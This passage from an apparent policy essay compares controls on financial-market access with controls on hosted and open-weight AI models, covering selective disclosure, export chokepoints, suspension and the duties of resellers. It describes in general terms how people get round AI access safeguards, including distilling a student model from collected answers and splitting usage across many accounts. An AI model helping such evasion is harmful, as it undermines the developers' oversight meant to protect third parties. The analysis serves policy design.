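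Knight's own loss was about 38 times its fine, so it had a strong reason to improve its controls even without a regulator. An AI developer has less reason if a customer uses its model to attack a hospital, because most of the loss falls on the hospital. Brokers make basic mistakes despite the risk of large losses. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that leave some types of order out of their price checks, or let an exchange set their financial limits without their own involvement.

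### Telling everyone at once

In the late 1990s, some American companies warned favoured analysts and large investors about their results before telling the public. Those investors could then sell before others knew. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) introduced Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", to stop this. A company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If the company discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly. The current text, in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential.

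Insider-trading law covers what people do with such information. Under a rule the SEC adopted at the same time, someone trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they buy or sell, with exceptions such as trades they had already planned.

Early access to a model looks a lot like selective disclosure, since the chosen testers gain an advantage over competitors who have to wait. But a rule copied from Regulation FD wouldn't forbid it. The SEC first proposed covering disclosures to anyone outside the company, then narrowed the rule after critics said it would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers, partners and regulators. A software company that tests a model is a customer, and a confidentiality agreement would exempt its early access anyway.

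The principle works better for information about a model than for the model itself. A developer can tell all its customers at once when a model will launch, what it will cost and when an older one will close. This takes almost no effort and puts nobody in danger. Giving every customer the model at once may be impossible if computing capacity is short, and unwise if defenders need a head start. Under a fair disclosure rule for AI, Anthropic could still have let Stripe test Fable 5 early, but if it had told Stripe the launch date and price, it would have had to tell Stripe's competitors too.

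Some people already seem to profit from knowing release dates. The Information reported that in December 2025, four accounts on the betting site Polymarket together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The bets raised suspicions of inside knowledge, but nobody had proved them. The sums were small, but a start-up that knew the date could gain far more by timing its own launch around the release.

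The SEC also worried that executives would use information to win favour. Companies sometimes shut analysts out of calls and meetings for writing negative reports, which gave analysts a reason to write favourable ones. A developer that chooses who tests its models early can put the same pressure on testers and reviewers. Equal disclosure wouldn't remove that pressure, because early access would still be selective. Publishing the criteria for choosing testers, which a duty of equal treatment would also require, would do more to reduce it.

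Critics of Regulation FD worried that companies would stop talking to outsiders for fear of breaking it. AI developers under a similar rule might stop briefing customers on future models. The SEC addressed this by punishing only knowing or reckless breaches and by ensuring that a breach would not by itself let investors sue. A rule for AI could include both limits.

### Cutting a country off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a country can turn its place in a network into power over others. A country that controls a central part of the network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, offers both kinds of power, and so does a hosted AI model. The host can withdraw the model from foreign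 users and see what they ask. Their requests may reveal more than a bank transfer, which shows who paid whom, because a request may include the whole contract behind a payment.

How much a country gains from controlling a chokepoint depends on what alternatives others have. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies control 80% to 90% or more of financial services in many countries. They find that power rises steeply as control becomes complete. A country that depends on a supplier for 95% of an essential service has to accept almost any terms, but at 85% it has meaningful options. An alternative weakens the dominant power most as it grows from 1% of the market to 10%. Russia, for example, began building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after sanctions threatened it in 2014. The three economists think this helps explain why the much broader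 sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

A rough starting point for AI is the estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of spending on model APIs in 2025. If the other 12% went to suppliers beyond the US government's reach, American power over ordinary AI work would already be close to the level where it starts to decline. But market share is a poor guide to the options of customers who need the best model. A bank can choose from many suppliers to summarise documents, but may have only two if it wants to find its software flaws before attackers do. The Economist leader that The Straits Times reprinted as *AI has granted America vast new powers* points out that a defender using a slightly older model than its attacker could lose because of a single flaw that only the newer model finds.

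Alternatives also arrive much faster in AI. Russia had eight years to prepare for the sanctions of 2022. American government evaluators judged in 2026 that DeepSeek V4, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to ORF Middle East. A new payment system is useless until other banks join it. A country can switch to another AI model without waiting for its trading partners, because the model's ability to do tasks such as writing code does not depend on how many others use it.

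Running a model requires computers, and The Economist estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. Washington could therefore lose control of the models but keep much of its control over the computers needed to run them.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites the end of the June shutdown as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the shutdown's 18 days were too short to show it. Few large customers could have switched in that time, and the government said it lifted the controls because of Anthropic's promises about security.

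Rohozinski argues that using access as a weapon drives people to alternatives. He says sanctions help stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the dollar, and controls on AI chips help DeepSeek. He cites the rapid growth of stablecoin use in Africa and Asia, but also says that many of the new users never had a bank account, so sanctions can explain only part of that growth. Clayton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that a dominant country can be better off binding itself to use its power rarely, because others then have less reason to build alternatives.

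Other countries have chokepoints too. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter), Farrell describes how China's control of rare earths, metals that many industries need, pushed the United States to moderate its own threats.

### Why markets are easier to control

Five features make access to a financial market controllable. Hosted models share some of them, but released weights share almost none.

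| Feature | Financial market | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps the ledger | Yes, and a trade counts only if it is in the records | It keeps logs, but answers are useful without them | No |
| Every order passes a check | Yes, when brokers follow the rules | Possible, but harder to get right | No, if users run their own copy |
| Exclusion ends participation | Yes, if every broker refuses | It ends new answers only | No |
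| Users are identifiable and liable | Mostly, and the broker is liable too | Partly | The publisher perhaps, but rarely the users |
| Substitutes are poor | Often, especially for dollar payments | For the hardest tasks, for some months | Anyone can keep using the copy they have |

The ledger matters most because a share is essentially an entry in somebody's records. If the record keepers refuse to register a sale, the sale hasn't happened. Exchanges can also cancel, or "break", some mistaken trades afterwards. But deleting a developer's log of a model's answer wouldn't take the answer away from the person who received it.

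Checks are also easier to design for orders than for requests to a model. An order consists mostly of numbers, so a broker can add up 120,000 of them and compare the total with a limit. Requests to a model don't come with a measure of danger that can be added up, so a classifier has to judge what each one means and what someone could do with the answer.

Users are hard to identify in both fields. Anthropic couldn't tell in June which of its users were foreign, and traders with naked access used a broker's identifier. But the broker was legally responsible, so the authorities always had someone to pursue. The resellers who passed Claude to Chinese developers had no comparable duty to check what their customers did with it.

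Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* notes that American restrictions are based on the assumptions that the technology won't leak and that nobody will copy it, which it calls "fairly stringent". Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once a buyer has it, while a model's host can keep changing what the model will do for each customer. The host therefore has more continuing control than an arms exporter, but only over the model's future answers.

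### Two suspensions

Suppose a trader and an AI customer each lose access after a month. The trader bought and sold shares through a broker and still holds $100,000 worth. The customer spent $100,000 on 2.5 billion tokens of output from a model, at $40 per million. It used a billion tokens to write software and the rest to collect 1.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, then trained a student model on those answers. It collected about ten times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

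| At the moment of suspension | What the suspension does | What anyone can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's unfilled orders | Cancels them | Nothing left to undo |
| The trader's completed trades | Leaves them in place | An exchange can cancel some mistaken trades, and a court can order repayment |
| The trader's strategy | Leaves the trader knowing it, but unable to use it in that market | Nothing |
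| The customer's unfinished requests | Stops them | Nothing left to undo |
| The customer's code and saved answers | Leaves them in use | A court can order deletion, but copies are hard to find |
| The customer's student model | Leaves it running | The same, and nothing at all once others have downloaded it |

A trader who loses access can't place any more orders through that broker, or anywhere else if other brokers also refuse. A customer who loses access to an AI model can't get any more answers from it, but the customer's software still works, and a student model trained on the original's answers can keep answering as many questions as the customer's computers allow.

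This also weakens the threat of suspension. Suppose access is worth 100 a month to the customer, and after a month the code and the student model together can provide 60 of that without it. The customer would then lose only 40 a month if suspended, compared with 100 on the first day. The trader's position doesn't improve in this way, because a month of trading doesn't let anyone keep trading without a market.

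The customer's copies do go out of date. If better models halve their value every six months, it falls from 60 to 30 after six months and 15 after a year, and the monthly loss from suspension rises from 40 to 70 and then 85. Suspension therefore hurts a customer that needs a current model, such as a company selling a coding assistant, but has almost no effect on someone who wanted a single exploit and already has it.

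Since the threat is strongest at the beginning, a developer should be most cautious with new customers. If it had capped this customer's first-month usage at a twentieth of the actual level, the customer would have collected only 75,000 answers for its student model. But honest start-ups would have to wait for full access, and a determined distiller could open 20 accounts to get around the limit.

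### Markets leak too

Someone could object that this exaggerates the difference, because traders also keep price data and whatever they have learned, and rivals copy profitable strategies. The SEC's 2010 release mentions that some customers value direct market access partly because it helps keep their strategies confidential.

Millions of answers from a model can help someone build a rival model, but nobody could open a rival exchange with a complete record of every trade on the New York Stock Exchange, because the record doesn't come with any buyers or sellers. A copied trading strategy also makes money only when someone uses it in a market, and it usually makes less as more people use it. Exploits lose their value too, since they stop working on software that defenders have patched. A model trained on another model's answers can keep its general skill at finding flaws after those patches,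 although better models eventually overtake it.

Inside information is a closer parallel, since nobody can make a person forget it. Two things limit the harm in markets. First, anyone who profits from the information has to trade, and trades leave records. The Polymarket accounts attracted suspicion because the site displayed their bets. Somebody who uses a stolen model at home leaves no such record. Second, publishing the information removes the insider's advantage. But if criminals stole a model that was unusually good at hacking, releasing it to everyone would make things much worse.

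So the objection is right that exclusion never removes everything, but the things it leaves behind are far less useful in finance.

### Which rules carry over

Vetting carries over most easily, and AI developers already do it. They could also copy the way the market access rule treats intermediaries. A company that resells a model, or builds a product on it, would be responsible for everything its customers do under its API key and would have to check their requests before the model answers. This could allow products that Anthropic's security programme now excludes, such as a chatbot that lets a firm's own customers prompt a less restricted model. Anthropic could hold the firm responsible, so the firm would have a reason to choose its customers carefully.

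A broker can cap its exposure to a customer in dollars, but the possible harm from an AI model is too large for a start-up to do the same. If a customer shut down a power grid, the start-up couldn't pay for the damage. Without insurance or a limit on what start-ups would owe, only large firms could afford to take part. Small brokers complained in 2010 that compulsory checks would take away a speed advantage that helped them compete with larger firms. The SEC agreed, but thought the risk to the whole market justified the rule. That argument is just as strong for restricted hacking models but much weaker for ordinary ones.

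Checks before use also carry over, as does the requirement that the gatekeeper control them. That requirement would affect Anthropic's plan to let business customers do the human review of their own flagged traffic. Under the broker standard, Anthropic could delegate this review to a vetted bank that knew its staff better than Anthropic did, but not to a start-up it knew little about. Anthropic would still be responsible for anything the bank missed. The yearly review required of brokers would be too infrequent, because Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. Its chief executive would instead have to certify the safeguards for each model.

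The financial-market principle of equal disclosure also applies to launch dates, prices, closures and admission criteria, but not to the models themselves or to the technical details of safeguards, since publishing those details would help attackers.

Penalties that depend on exclusion carry over badly from finance to AI. Suspension is still useful because it stops further harm and denies access to future models, but a developer can't rely on it to deter someone who already has what they wanted. The same applies to governments. Lowy Institute, the Australian think tank, complains that the United States can withdraw a model from other countries "without recourse". Chicago Policy Review suggests reserving that power for emergencies. Under its proposal, allies would report security incidents and limit who else could use what they received, in return for better models and clear guarantees. This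 resembles the self-restraint that Clayton and colleagues recommend, and it would suit AI better than finance because American leverage over models probably won't last as long as leverage over payments.

Checking use and suspending access both fail once a developer releases a model's weights. A company that hosts the model for others can still vet its customers and filter their requests, but anyone it turns away can download the same model. Only the developer's check before release covers every user, and that check has to include testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed.
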